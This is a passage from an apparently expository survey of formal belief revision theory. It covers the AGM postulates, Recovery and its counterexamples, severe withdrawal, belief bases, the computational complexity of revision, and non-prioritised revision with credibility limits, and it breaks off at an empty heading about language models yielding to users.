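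The belief that the alarm is on survives because the agent is even surer that the door is locked or the alarm is on, which is false only at rank 3. Once it learns that the door is unlocked, it can infer that the alarm is on. The maxim holds when an agent learns only that two of its beliefs are not both true, because Gärdenfors and Makinson defined entrenchment that way, but it fails as a general rule for settling conflicts. Rott proves that a pair of beliefs that violates it exists whenever the agent believed the negation of the input more firmly than its least entrenched beliefs and ends up believing more than the input and its consequences.

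### Can the maxim be saved?

A defender of minimal change can apply the idea to contraction instead, where comparison is easier because the agent only loses beliefs. If one contracted set includes another, the larger set is closer to K. Rott answers that this advantage disappears when the agent adds the new information. For example, Cn({q}) keeps more of K than Cn(∅) does, but adding ¬p turns them into Cn({¬p, q}) and Cn({¬p}), which cannot be compared for closeness to K.

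The representation theorems suggest another defence. An agent that obeys all eight postulates always moves to the worlds it ranks most plausible among those that fit the input, so it does minimise something. Rott replies that the theorems do not show that this ranking measures how much the agent changes its mind. The agent also keeps every world that ties for most plausible, even if it loses beliefs it could have kept by picking just one.

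One could also apply the maxim to the ranking itself by changing as few of its comparisons as possible. The agent would then accept each new belief at the lowest level of entrenchment and give up the newest belief first at the next conflict.

The last defender of minimal change that Rott considers says that only true beliefs are worth keeping, so an agent should lose as few truths as it can. Suppose it is raining, and an agent has no view about the weather but wrongly believes the door is locked. The agent also believes "the door is locked or it is raining", which is true. When the agent learns that the door is unlocked, it must give up this true belief unless it comes to believe that it is raining. The same happens with every matter on which the agent has no view. Rott proves that an agent can minimise its loss of truths only by forming an opinion about everything. He also proves that an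 agent whose new information contradicts its beliefs loses some truth unless it ends up believing every truth.

Nobody would miss most of these lost truths, which suggests that part of the problem is counting every logical consequence as a belief. Rott argues that conservatism does not explain the AGM rules, not that people should be less conservative about their beliefs. He regards the supplementary postulates, which coordinate an agent's responses to different inputs, as the theory's real hallmark.

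### Forgetting everything, and Parikh's remedy

When an agent that revises by full meet contraction learns a sentence p that contradicts its belief set K, it keeps only p and its consequences, so K\*p = Cn({p}). Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, calls this the trivial update and points out that it satisfies the six basic postulates. It also satisfies the supplementary postulates, because it follows a ranking that puts the worlds compatible with K at rank 0 and all other worlds at rank 1.

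This agent satisfies the recovery postulate. When it gives up p, it keeps "if p, then r" for every old belief r, so adding p back restores them all. If it adds ¬p instead, it can't use those conditionals to get its old beliefs back.

Parikh's remedy starts from subject matter. If he turns out to be wrong about where his children are, he should not change his beliefs about an election in India. To make this exact, he divides the basic sentences of the language into separate vocabularies, L1 and L2. They split K if K = Cn({A, B}), where A uses only the vocabulary of L1 and B only that of L2. Parikh proved that every belief set has a single finest splitting, and Kourousias and Makinson (2007), in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*, extended the result to infinite sets of formulas. His new axiom, P, says that if the input C belongs to L1, the agent should revise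 only that part of its beliefs:

K\*C = (Cn({A}) \*′ C) + B

Here \*′ is revision within L1. For example, suppose an agent's beliefs are the consequences of p, "q or r", and s. The finest splitting groups q and r together and leaves p and s each on their own. If the agent learns that p and q are both false, the input affects only the groups containing p and q, so the agent must keep believing s. The trivial update would discard s, so it violates the axiom.

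Parikh proves that some operation satisfies both his axiom and the six basic postulates, at least for consistent beliefs and inputs. But the operation he constructs still discards all prior beliefs about the affected subjects. In the example, it discards "q or r", although the agent could have kept that belief and concluded that r is true.

The axiom also depends on which sentences count as basic. Cn({p, q}) splits into a belief about the lock and a belief about the alarm, so every agent with that belief set must still believe that the alarm is on after finding the door unlocked. This is wrong if the alarm arms itself only when the door is locked. Parikh's discussion shows that changing the vocabulary can avoid the problem. If his children Vikram and Uma have gone to a film together, he can take "both are home or neither is" as basic, in place of "Vikram is home". When he learns that Uma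 is home, he keeps the belief that they are together and concludes that Vikram is home too. An agent could treat the lock and the alarm the same way. But somebody has to decide which matters are connected before the axiom can give the right answer, and the belief set does not contain that decision.

### Recovery, Cleopatra and George

Recovery, the AGM rule against needless losses in contraction, sometimes gives the right result. If someone stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there, she should return to her earlier beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases where Recovery gives the wrong result.

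In one counterexample to Recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells him that the book is a historical novel, so he stops believing that she had a child at all. Then a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. He should now believe only that she had a child, but Recovery requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

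In the other, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. She receives information that makes her give up the belief that he is a criminal, so she also gives up the belief that he is a mass murderer. She then learns that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, Recovery requires her to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

Fermé (1998), in *Contraction without Recovery*, traces the problem to a conditional belief that Recovery preserves. When the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, Recovery requires him to keep "if Cleopatra had a child, she had both a son and a daughter". He believed this conditional only because he believed she had a son and a daughter, but he must keep it after giving up those beliefs. If he then learns that she did have a child, he has to conclude again that she had both.

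A natural response is to try a weaker rule against needless loss. Core-retainment says that an agent may give up a belief r when contracting by p only if r helps to imply p. More exactly, K must include some belief set that does not contain p but would contain it after expansion by r. Even this rule implies Recovery for belief sets. Let r be any belief in K, and consider the conditional "if p, then r". If the conditional helped some belief set to imply p, that set would already contain "if (if p, then r), then p". In classical logic this sentence is equivalent to p, so the set would already contain p. The agent therefore has to keep the conditional, and adding p back restores r.

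Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, defend Recovery by considering where the information comes from. If one source says that Cleopatra had no children and then takes it back, the agent has lost its reason for dropping the son and the daughter, and should believe in them again. They think the counterexamples tacitly assume different sources. They are right that it matters whether the agent's reason for giving up a belief still stands, but it can still stand when both pieces of information come from the same source. If the friend who revealed that the book was a novel adds that Cleopatra did have a child, the agent still shouldn't rely on the book to conclude that she had a son and a daughter.

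*Recovery Recovered* (2000) offers a different defence: people in these examples mean to give up more than the sentence they mention, and the context determines how much more. Makinson, reviewing the paper, recalled that he had blamed the practice of representing a belief state as a closed set of sentences, with no record of how the agent acquired or justified them. These defences explain why the dollar and Cleopatra examples call for different treatment, but they add something that the belief set leaves out.

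### Severe withdrawal

Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, propose a principled way to give up beliefs without satisfying Recovery. To give up p, an AGM agent readmits as possible the most plausible worlds where p is false. Rott and Pagnucco object that the agent leaves out other worlds it considers at least as plausible, only because p is true in them. Their agent readmits every world at least as plausible as the most plausible ones where p is false. It keeps a belief r if r is more entrenched than p, whereas an AGM agent keeps r if p ∨ r is more entrenched than p.

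With the ranking in the table above, an AGM agent that gives up "the door is locked" readmits only ¬pq and still believes that the alarm is on. Severe withdrawal also readmits p¬q, which is more plausible than ¬pq. The agent then believes only that the door is locked or the alarm is on. If it adds back "the door is locked", it does not regain its belief about the alarm, so Recovery fails.

Severe withdrawal has a property called expulsiveness: for any two beliefs p and r that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. To keep r when giving up p, the agent needs p < r, and to keep p when giving up r, it needs r < p. Both cannot hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief without losing the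 other, but severe withdrawal does not allow this. Rott and Pagnucco concede that expulsiveness is undesirable and call it a "bitter pill".

None of this affects revision. An agent that gives up p in order to add ¬p will then discard every world in which p is true, so it doesn't matter which of those worlds the contraction readmitted. Rott and Pagnucco prove that each AGM contraction satisfying all eight postulates has exactly one severe withdrawal that leads to the same revisions.

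Levi reached the same operation independently and called it mild contraction. He measured loss by the value of the information given up, not by which sentences disappear, and this operation keeps that loss as small as possible. Whether the operation counts as severe or mild therefore depends on what the agent is supposed to minimise.

Other proposals try to avoid both extremes. Fermé's agent gives up the troublesome conditional along with the original belief. This avoids the problem in the Cleopatra example, but it requires a selection function to pick out the conditional. Fermé, Garapa and Nayak (2024) study "ring withdrawals", whose results lie between AGM contraction and severe withdrawal. The July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery as an open problem. Recovery fails for contraction on belief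 bases, which do not contain all their logical consequences.

### Other ways to define a minimal change

*Model Change for Description Logic Concepts* (2026) notes that in some logics no operation can satisfy the principles of minimal change. In logics where one can, the meaning of "minimal" depends on what is being minimized.

Schulte, in *Minimal Belief Change and Pareto-Optimality*, distinguishes the beliefs an agent retracts from the beliefs it adds. A change is Pareto-minimal if no other way of accepting the input would retract less without adding more, or add less without retracting more. In his example, a cognitive scientist believes only that if SOAR, an AI system, is not intelligent, then no machine is. She learns that SOAR is not intelligent. She can keep her old belief and conclude that no machine is intelligent, which adds a belief. Or she can drop the old belief and still have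 no view about other machines. Both changes are Pareto-minimal, but AGM allows only the one that keeps the old belief, because what she learned is compatible with it and Vacuity applies.

Schulte proves that a change is Pareto-minimal exactly when it meets three conditions. The agent accepts the input, it adds only what follows from the input and its old beliefs together, and it changes nothing if it already believed the input. An agent will also obey Vacuity only if it gives absolute priority to avoiding retractions. When the input contradicts the agent's old beliefs, the three conditions exclude almost nothing. Even an agent that comes to believe every sentence, contradictions included, has made a Pareto-minimal change, because it has retracted nothing.

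Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, argues that conservatism is an economic principle rather than a logical one. Logic concerns whether beliefs are consistent and inferences sound, while the reason not to discard beliefs needlessly is that they are useful in acting and take effort to acquire. Doyle would therefore have an agent choose its new belief set according to its preferences, which can take into account the effort of computing the result. If the agent has to give up one of two equally entrenched beliefs, AGM requires it to give up both. Doyle objects that keeping only what the best options have in common is usually worse than choosing any one of them, and would let the agent pick one.

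He proves that an agent that contracts by preference in this way must obey Closure, Inclusion and Success, but can violate all the other AGM contraction postulates. If it always prefers believing more to believing less, it obeys all eight. But its contractions are then maxichoice, so revision can leave it with an opinion about everything.

Doyle denies that believing more is always better. Winston Smith, the hero of Orwell's *1984*, is better off not knowing some facts about his world, because he cannot hide what he knows and will be tortured if he reveals it. This gives Smith a reason to wish he did not believe those facts, but it is not evidence that they are false. In Doyle's account, an agent can consider how probable a belief is, but weighs that against the belief's comfort and drawbacks.

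## Belief bases and the reasons behind beliefs

Many of the difficulties with minimal change come from treating every logical consequence of a belief as another belief. If an agent believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, its belief set also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". The agent's only reason to believe the second sentence is its belief about Shakespeare, so if it gives up that belief, it has no reason to keep the second sentence. A belief base is a set of sentences, not closed under logical consequence, that contains only beliefs held independently of other beliefs. It leaves out the beliefs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "merely derived", such as the sentence about Shakespeare or Dickens.

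An agent with the base A still believes everything in Cn(A), but it changes A directly and loses a derived belief once the remaining base no longer implies it.

### Same beliefs, different bases

Suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe's base is {p, q}. Bob's is {p, p ↔ q}, since he infers q from p and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Both men have the belief set Cn({p, q}). When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe's base becomes {¬p, q}, so he still expects Smith to vote for it. Bob's becomes {¬p, p ↔ q}, so he now believes that she won't.

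The same two outcomes were logically possible when the agent found the door unlocked. AGM can reproduce them by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions. With belief bases, the difference comes from which beliefs each man holds independently of his others, and in this case neither man needs an ordering as well.

The drawback is that the result depends on how the beliefs are divided into sentences. If Abe's base held the single sentence p & q, he would have the same belief set, but he would lose q if he gave up p. Nebel (1996) notes in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* that researchers have often criticised this sensitivity to syntax, but he thinks it is reasonable when the sentences have a special status, as database entries do. That is fair if whoever wrote the entries divided them carefully. But if one clerk enters two facts together and another enters them separately, the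 same correction will change their databases differently for no good reason.

### Remainders and kernels

Partial meet contraction works on bases much as it does on belief sets, except that the remainders are the largest subsets of the base that do not imply the unwanted sentence.

Kernel contraction instead starts with the sets of beliefs that imply the sentence to be given up. A kernel for a sentence is a minimal set that implies it, so removing any member leaves a set that does not. An incision function selects at least one member of every kernel in the base for removal, and the agent keeps the rest. Nebel describes an earlier relative of this method, the "safe" contraction that Alchourrón and Makinson proposed in 1985, in which an ordering of the beliefs determines what the agent removes.

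For example, suppose an agent's base contains three beliefs:

- p: the door is locked.
- p ∨ q: the door is locked or the alarm is on. (A neighbour remembers seeing to at least one of them.)
- p → q: if the door is locked, the alarm is on.

The agent now has to give up q, "the alarm is on". The conditional p → q implies q when combined with either p or p ∨ q. In the second case, q follows whichever half of the neighbour's report is true. So there are two remainders, {p, p ∨ q} and {p → q}. The agent can end up with either one. If it selects both, it keeps only the sentences they share, and since they share none, its base is empty.

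The kernels are {p, p → q} and {p ∨ q, p → q}. If the agent cuts only the conditional, it keeps {p, p ∨ q}. If it cuts p and p ∨ q, it keeps {p → q}. But it may also cut p from the first kernel and the conditional from the second, which leaves {p ∨ q}. No selection of remainders gives this result, and it removes p unnecessarily, since the agent could have kept p after cutting the conditional. Every partial meet contraction on a base is a kernel contraction, but this example shows that the converse is false.

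Partial meet contraction can be wasteful in another way. In an example adapted from Nebel, an agent's base has two entries, "the door is locked and it is raining" and "the alarm is on and it is raining". The agent learns that the door is not locked or the alarm is not on. Each of the two remainders contains one entry, and both imply that it is raining. But they share no entry, so an agent that selects both loses its belief about the rain. Marianne Winslett called this policy "when in doubt, throw it out". The agent could instead keep everything that both remainders imply, but its new base would then contain sentences, such as "it is raining", that were not in the old one.

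### What replaces Recovery

Contraction on bases does not satisfy Recovery, the postulate that caused the problem in the Cleopatra example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with an example from Levi. An agent believes that someone tossed a coin (c) and that it landed heads (h). To consider whether it would have landed heads supposing someone tossed it, she removes c and then puts it back. She should then have no view about how the coin landed.

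If she removes c from her belief set and then adds it again, Recovery guarantees that she also regains h. Suppose instead that she removes c from a base containing c, h and some unrelated background beliefs. Since h implies c, she has to remove h too. The conditional "if someone tossed the coin, it landed heads" followed from her base but was never in it, so she does not keep it, and adding c again does not restore h.

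Without Recovery, something else has to prevent needless losses. On bases, the Relevance postulate does this:

If q ∈ A and q ∉ A÷p, then there is a set A′ such that A÷p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, p ∉ Cn(A′) and p ∈ Cn(A′ ∪ {q}).

The agent may drop q only if some part of the old base contains everything the agent keeps and implies p only once q is added. Levi's agent may drop h, because her background beliefs imply c only once h is added. She may not drop any of the background beliefs, since none of them helps to imply c.

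The wasteful cut in the kernel example violates Relevance. The agent kept p ∨ q and dropped p, but adding p to what it kept does not imply q. Kernel contraction satisfies only core-retainment, which on bases is weaker than Relevance because A′ can be any subset of the old base, even one that omits beliefs the agent keeps.

Sven Ove Hansson, who developed much of the theory of bases, proved that partial meet contractions on a base are exactly the operations that satisfy Success, Inclusion, Relevance and Uniformity. Uniformity requires that if the subsets of the base that imply p are the same ones that imply q, then giving up p has the same result as giving up q.

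### Repairing a contradiction

Suppose two people have told an agent opposite things about the door, and its base is {p, ¬p, r}, where r is "it is raining". This base implies every sentence but contains only three. Its largest consistent subsets are {p, r} and {¬p, r}. The agent can choose one of them or, if it has no preference, keep only r. This operation, called consolidation, contracts the base A by a contradiction, written ⊥, so the result is A÷⊥.

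A belief set cannot be repaired like this, because there is only one inconsistent belief set, whatever the agent believed before.

Because a base can survive a contradiction, an agent can revise it in two ways:

- Internal revision: (A÷¬p) ∪ {p}, in the same order as the Levi identity.
- External revision: (A ∪ {p})÷¬p, in the reverse order.

Internal revision passes through a stage at which the agent believes neither p nor ¬p, and external revision through one at which it may believe both. The order of adding and removing beliefs matters because it affects what the agent can take into account when choosing what to give up. Suppose Abe's base contains one belief about the door lock and one about the alarm. In one case he learns only that at least one of these beliefs is wrong, and in another he also learns that there are scratches around the keyhole. Logically, each input conflicts only with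 the two old beliefs taken together, so by Uniformity internal revision must keep the same old beliefs in both cases. In external revision, the information about the scratches is already in the base when Abe chooses, so he can drop the belief about the lock in that case and the belief about the alarm in the other.

Hansson wrote in *In defense of base contraction* (1992) that the most important argument for belief bases is repeated change, which the closed-set approach had not yet accounted for satisfactorily. Whether bases have this advantage depends on the operation used to change them. Doyle points out that an early method of Nebel's sometimes replaces all the old sentences with a single new one, which the next contraction may discard.

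### How much justification comes back

Unlike a belief set, a base distinguishes what the agent believes independently from what it merely infers. But it doesn't record the grounds for the independent beliefs, which may be observations or prejudices. The agent that pushed the bolt home and the agent that read the jammed light can both have the base {p, q}.

Doyle's truth maintenance system recorded the reasons for a program's beliefs. If the program inferred C from A and B, the system stored a justification linking C to them. A and B had justifications of their own, and the chain ended in premises that needed none. When the program ran into a contradiction, the system could follow these links back to the statements responsible and withdraw one of them.

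One could also find the kernels of a base to see which of its sentences imply C. *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence* (Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues, 2017) studies how kernels relate to dependence among beliefs. But kernels cover every possible derivation, even those the agent has never noticed, whereas a truth maintenance system records only the inferences the program has made. If C follows from the base in two ways and the program has found only one, it withdraws C when it loses that one, at least until it finds the other. An agent with a base keeps C. The truth maintenance system is therefore closer to Levi's "performance", and the base to his "commitment".

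Many writers have connected bases and belief sets with an older dispute about justification, usually treating bases as foundationalist and belief sets as coherentist. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that the rest depend on them. Coherentists hold that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Hansson rejects this pairing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Coherentists say that all beliefs contribute to justifying others, but they hardly mean this to include "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which people believe only because they believe that it is Paris. A logically closed belief set is full of such sentences, and the logical relations among them do not amount to coherence. The link between bases and foundationalism is also doubtful, because a base shows which beliefs are independent but not which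 of those are justified, which a foundationalist needs to know.

In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies argue that a theory of belief revision should follow from a theory of reasoning, and that beliefs and their logical relations contain too little information to determine a revision. Their own theory, which Pollock implemented in an AI system called OSCAR, starts from perceptions. If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red, but a defeasible one, meaning that further information can defeat it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the object is not red. An undercutting defeater attacks only the connection between the reason and the conclusion. For example, if red lights are shining on the object, its looking red no longer shows that it is red, although it may be.

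Undercutting is a problem for AGM's Vacuity postulate. "Red lights are shining on it" is logically compatible with "it is red", so an AGM agent with no view about the lighting must add the new sentence and keep the old one. A sensible agent would instead stop believing that the object is red. A defender of AGM could reply that the agent had assumed normal lighting, so the new information did contradict its beliefs. This reply handles the lighting example, but applying it generally would require an agent to have an opinion in advance about everything that might undercut its reasons.

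Pollock and Gillies also argue that an agent's state has to include conclusions it does not believe. Suppose Smith and Jones are equally reliable, and each says that the other is a liar. The agent should believe neither accusation. If Smith then says that it is raining, the agent should not believe that either, because the accusation against Smith is unresolved. A belief set omits the accusation, since the agent doesn't believe it. Pollock and Gillies therefore replace the belief set with an inference graph, which records every conclusion the agent has drawn, what it drew the conclusion from and what would defeat it. The input to a revision is a whole argument for a sentence, because different arguments for the same sentence can have different effects on the agent's other beliefs. They conclude that virtually all the AGM postulates are false on the best interpretation they can find.

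Arguments in the graph also have strengths. An argument is as strong as its weakest step, and a conclusion is as well justified as its strongest undefeated argument. The second rule is questionable because it implies that two independent, equally reliable witnesses support a claim no better than one does.

Pollock and Gillies put a great deal of justification back into the theory without needing a concept of knowledge. The agent that reads the jammed light has an undefeated argument that the door is locked, as long as it has no reason to suspect the light. An agent that knows the door is locked, because its light works, could have exactly the same graph.

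### What revision costs

A belief set is infinite, so a program cannot store it sentence by sentence, but it can store a finite base. Entrenchment orderings are also hard to store. Nebel notes that they can be doubly exponential in the size of the base, while an ordering of the base itself needs only one place for each sentence.

Suppose an agent ranks its basic beliefs by importance, without ties. To accept new information, it goes down the list and keeps each belief that is compatible with the new information and the beliefs it has already kept. Nebel reports a proof that, in a finite propositional language, the revisions produced by such lists are exactly those that satisfy all eight AGM postulates. Doyle objects that a strict list is inflexible, because it can make an agent discard a thousand beliefs to save one that is only slightly more important than each of them.

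Revision can be slow even when the base is small. Nebel measures the difficulty by asking whether a revised base implies a given sentence. Answering this partly involves checking whether sentences are consistent, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the corresponding class for "no" answers. Nebel shows that revision is at least as hard as every problem in both classes, for any method that uses a manageable amount of information about preferences. Almeida and Casals therefore understate the difficulty of AGM revision when they call it "co-NP-complete", unless NP and coNP are equal, which few researchers expect.

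The exact difficulty depends on how the agent chooses what to keep. In this table, n is the combined length of the base, the input and the question. Horn sentences are rules with at most one conclusion, such as "if p and q, then r".

| What the agent keeps | Any propositional sentences | Horn sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever all the largest compatible subsets imply | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
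| Each compatible belief, going down a strict list | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | On the order of n² steps |
| Only beliefs ranked above the level where the conflict arises | Δ₂ᵖ[O(log n)]-complete | On the order of n log n steps |

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP questions, and the version in the last row allows only about log n such questions. In Π₂ᵖ, a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer with the same instant answers could check quickly. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. No one knows a polynomial-time method for any problem in the middle column, and one exists only if P = NP.

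Nebel proved the general result in the first row in 1991. *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1992) also proved it, along with the result for Horn sentences. The method is hard because there can be very many largest subsets and the agent has to reason within each. If the agent has thirty pairs of beliefs and learns that exactly one belief in each pair is true, there are 2³⁰ such subsets, more than a billion. Restricting the language to Horn sentences makes the reasoning easy but does not reduce the number of subsets. A strict list leaves only one subset to find, so the same restriction makes that method fast.

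Even writing down the result can be a problem. In the example with thirty pairs, the input itself sums up the new beliefs. But Nebel reports a theorem by Marco Cadoli and colleagues that some bases revised by the method in the first row have no compact representation. The theorem assumes that certain complexity classes differ, as most researchers believe. Winslett's policy of throwing out whatever is in doubt avoids this problem because its result always consists of the input and part of the old base.

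Answering questions about a sequence of revisions need not be harder than answering them about a single revision. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, prove that questions of the form "if p₁, then if p₂, and so on, would q be true?" are Π₂ᵖ-complete, as in the single-revision case. If the question can also contain negations between the steps, answering it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Liberatore (1997), in *The complexity of iterated belief revision*, also considers the complexity of computing the new base and of "committing" the changes.

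Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to implement in real agents, partly because small devices have become much more powerful. The complexity results concern worst cases, so they don't rule this out, but faster hardware helps some methods far more than others. Nebel calculates that a computer a million times faster can handle inputs a thousand times larger if a method takes n² steps, but only about twenty symbols longer if it takes 2ⁿ steps.

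## When new information should be refused

AGM's success postulate requires an agent to accept every input. Suppose an agent has just bolted a door and believes that the door is locked (p) and the alarm is on (q). A stranger then says that the door is unlocked and there is a parcel on the step (¬p & r). The postulate requires the agent to believe both claims, even though it bolted the door itself and has better reason to trust that than the stranger.

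### For and against success

A defender of AGM can say that it describes only the second of two stages. The agent first decides whether to believe the stranger. If it does, K\*p is the set of beliefs it should then have. On this view, an agent that ignores the stranger hasn't violated the postulate, because it never revised its beliefs.

Success is also hard to give up when revision represents supposing something for the sake of argument. Under the Ramsey test, which is based on a suggestion by the philosopher F. P. Ramsey, an agent believes "if p, then q" exactly when it would believe q after revising by p. If an agent believes that a door is locked and refuses to revise by "the door is unlocked", it still believes that the door is locked, so by the test it also believes "if the door is unlocked, then the door is locked".

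A weaker argument for accepting new information is that the newest information is the most reliable. *Accommodative Belief Revision* (Eloranta, Hakli and colleagues, 2008) mentions this argument before proposing an alternative. The argument makes sense for update, since old reports go out of date when the world changes, but in revision, hearing something later does not make it more likely to be true.

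One objection to the success postulate is that it requires an agent to accept even contradictory inputs, and an agent that accepts one ends up believing every sentence in the language (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Another is that some consistent inputs are too implausible to accept. *Revising the AGM Postulates* (Fermé 1999) cites Levi's observation that an agent sometimes questions the input and keeps its background beliefs, and sometimes questions both.

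The two-stage defence can handle these cases by leaving them to the first stage. But the agent has to consult its existing beliefs at that stage, because whether to trust the stranger depends partly on which of them it would have to give up. It can accept the remark about the parcel without giving up any, but the remark about the lock contradicts what it has just done. Much of what a theory of belief change ought to explain would then happen before AGM applies.

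### Ways to refuse

Theories that drop success are called non-prioritised, because they do not automatically give the input priority over old beliefs. In this table, s is the input, K a belief set and A a belief base:

| Operation | What it adds | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Screened revision | A core of protected beliefs | If s is consistent with the core, it revises by s and keeps the whole core. Otherwise it changes nothing. |
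| Credibility-limited revision | A set C of credible sentences | If s ∈ C, it moves to K\*s. Otherwise it keeps K. |
| Two-level credibility-limited revision | Two levels of credibility | It moves to K\*s if s is at the higher level and to K÷¬s if s is at the lower. Otherwise it keeps K. |
| Semi-revision | A way to choose what to drop from a contradictory base | It adds s and then removes the contradiction: (A ∪ {s})÷⊥. |
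| Selective revision | A function f that replaces the input, usually with a part of it | It moves to K\*f(s). |
| Shielded contraction | A set R of retractable sentences | Asked to give up s, it moves to K÷s if s ∈ R. Otherwise it keeps K. |

In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent rejects any claim that contradicts a core of protected beliefs. If "the door is locked" is in the core, the agent rejects the stranger's whole claim and so does not learn about the parcel. If the core instead contains only "if the alarm is on, the door is locked", the stranger's claim is consistent with it and the agent accepts the claim. Since the agent must keep the conditional, it concludes that the alarm is off.

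Credibility-limited revision is more general. Fermé illustrates it with two friends. Marco says he is having lunch with his father, and Elías says he is having lunch with the king. The listener believes Marco but not Elías, whose claim is beyond what the listener will accept. In the door example, if ¬p & r is not in C, the agent again learns nothing about the parcel.

*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) considers several conditions on C, including that everything a credible sentence implies is also credible, that if "p or q" is credible, so is at least one of p and q, and that no contradiction is credible. It proves that if C meets these three conditions and treats equivalent sentences alike, the agent behaves as if it had a set of core beliefs and refused exactly the inputs that contradict them. The agent also behaves as if it had divided possible worlds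 into credible and incredible ones, and accepted an input only if it is true in some credible world. Unlike Makinson's version, this one does not guarantee that the agent keeps its core beliefs when it accepts an input.

Refusing new information can also violate Subexpansion, one of AGM's supplementary postulates. In an example from Hansson and colleagues, an agent refuses to believe that a living dinosaur exists in Australia, and has no view about whether Australia has a living tree of a species that existed alongside the dinosaurs. If somebody asserts both, the agent refuses the whole statement. Subexpansion would still require it to believe in the tree, because the tree is compatible with what it believed after refusing the dinosaur. Hansson and colleagues therefore apply the postulate only when the agent has accepted the first claim.

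Selective revision lets the agent accept the claim about the parcel without accepting that the door is unlocked. If f(¬p & r) = r, the agent's new belief set is Cn({p, q, r}). In Fermé's example, a child tells a parent that a dinosaur has broken grandma's vase, and the parent believes only that the vase is broken.

It is not always obvious which part of a statement to keep. Eloranta and colleagues adapt an example of Hansson's in which Amy reports a three-toed woodpecker with a red forehead and a red rump. The listener, who knows that this species has neither, might conclude that she saw some other bird with those markings, or only that she saw a bird. The formal conditions on f allow even more choices. "If there is a parcel, the door is unlocked" follows from the stranger's claim, so f may select that sentence. The agent, which still believes that the door is locked, would then conclude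 that there is no parcel. This choice is compatible with even the strictest set of conditions in Fermé's theorems about selective revision.

In semi-revision, which Hansson introduced for belief bases, the agent adds the input and then treats it like any other belief. If the base is {p, q}, adding the stranger's claim gives {p, q, ¬p & r}. The agent can drop the claim or drop p. If it has no preference, it drops both and keeps only q, so the stranger has made it doubt that the door is locked without convincing it of anything. An agent using screened or credibility-limited revision never gives up a belief because of a claim it rejects. Here too, the result depends on how the information is divided into sentences. The logician André Fuhrmann extended semi-revision to inputs that contain several sentences. If the stranger's two remarks are added as separate sentences, the agent can believe the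 one about the parcel whatever it decides about the lock.

*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) allows a similar middle course for belief sets. If the stranger's claim is at the lower level of credibility, the agent stops believing that the door is locked but does not accept the claim. By Recovery, it keeps the belief that if the door is unlocked, there is a parcel, so if it then finds the door unlocked, it will conclude that there is a parcel. That is reasonable here, since the stranger would have been right about the lock.

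Shielded contraction applies when the stranger says only that the agent shouldn't be so sure the door is locked. If p is not in R, the agent keeps its belief in p. The set R is closely related to C, because an agent that will never give up p cannot consistently come to believe ¬p.

### Where the standard of credibility comes from

None of these theories explains which sentences should be credible, protected or retractable. Hansson and colleagues assume C, the set of credible sentences, and their theorems show only that someone could specify a core or a set of credible worlds instead. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, the ordering of worlds determines what the agent refuses. The agent ignores an input if none of the worlds where it is true counts as best. This removes the need for C, but somebody still has to choose the ordering.

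A single set C also makes no distinction between sources. "Elías is having lunch with the king" might deserve belief if it came from the king's secretary, but the sentence is either in C or not, whoever says it.

One could include the speaker in the input, so that the agent learns "a stranger says that the door is unlocked". The agent could safely accept that sentence, so the success postulate would hold. But Vacuity then causes the same problem as it did with the red lights. If the agent had no view about what the stranger would say, Vacuity requires it to add the report and keep believing that the door is locked, however trustworthy the speaker is.

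A sensible standard of credibility would favour sources that are usually right. Whether a source is reliable is a fact about the world, and some philosophers make reliability part of the definition of knowledge. But the formal definitions don't require C to favour reliable sources, so an agent could put every horoscope's predictions in C and still satisfy all the conditions above. A designer has a reason to prefer a C that tracks reliable sources, but the agent can use only its beliefs about which sources are reliable, and those may be false. The agent therefore needs beliefs about reliability, but it doesn't need a concept of knowledge.

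Eloranta and colleagues do use the word "knowledge". In their accommodative revision, an agent has ordinary beliefs and also knowledge that no input can change. It first revises the input by its knowledge, then revises its beliefs by the result. If it knows the door is locked, it may turn the stranger's claim into "the door is locked and there is a parcel". Eloranta and colleagues regard the altered input as an estimate of what the stranger would have said with the agent's knowledge.

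This knowledge must be consistent and the agent must believe it, but it doesn't have to be true. An agent that read the jammed indicator light could "know" in this sense that an unlocked door is locked. It would then alter every report to the contrary and could never discover its mistake. Protecting a belief from all future evidence makes sense only if the belief is true, which the theory does not require.

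### Language models that give in to users

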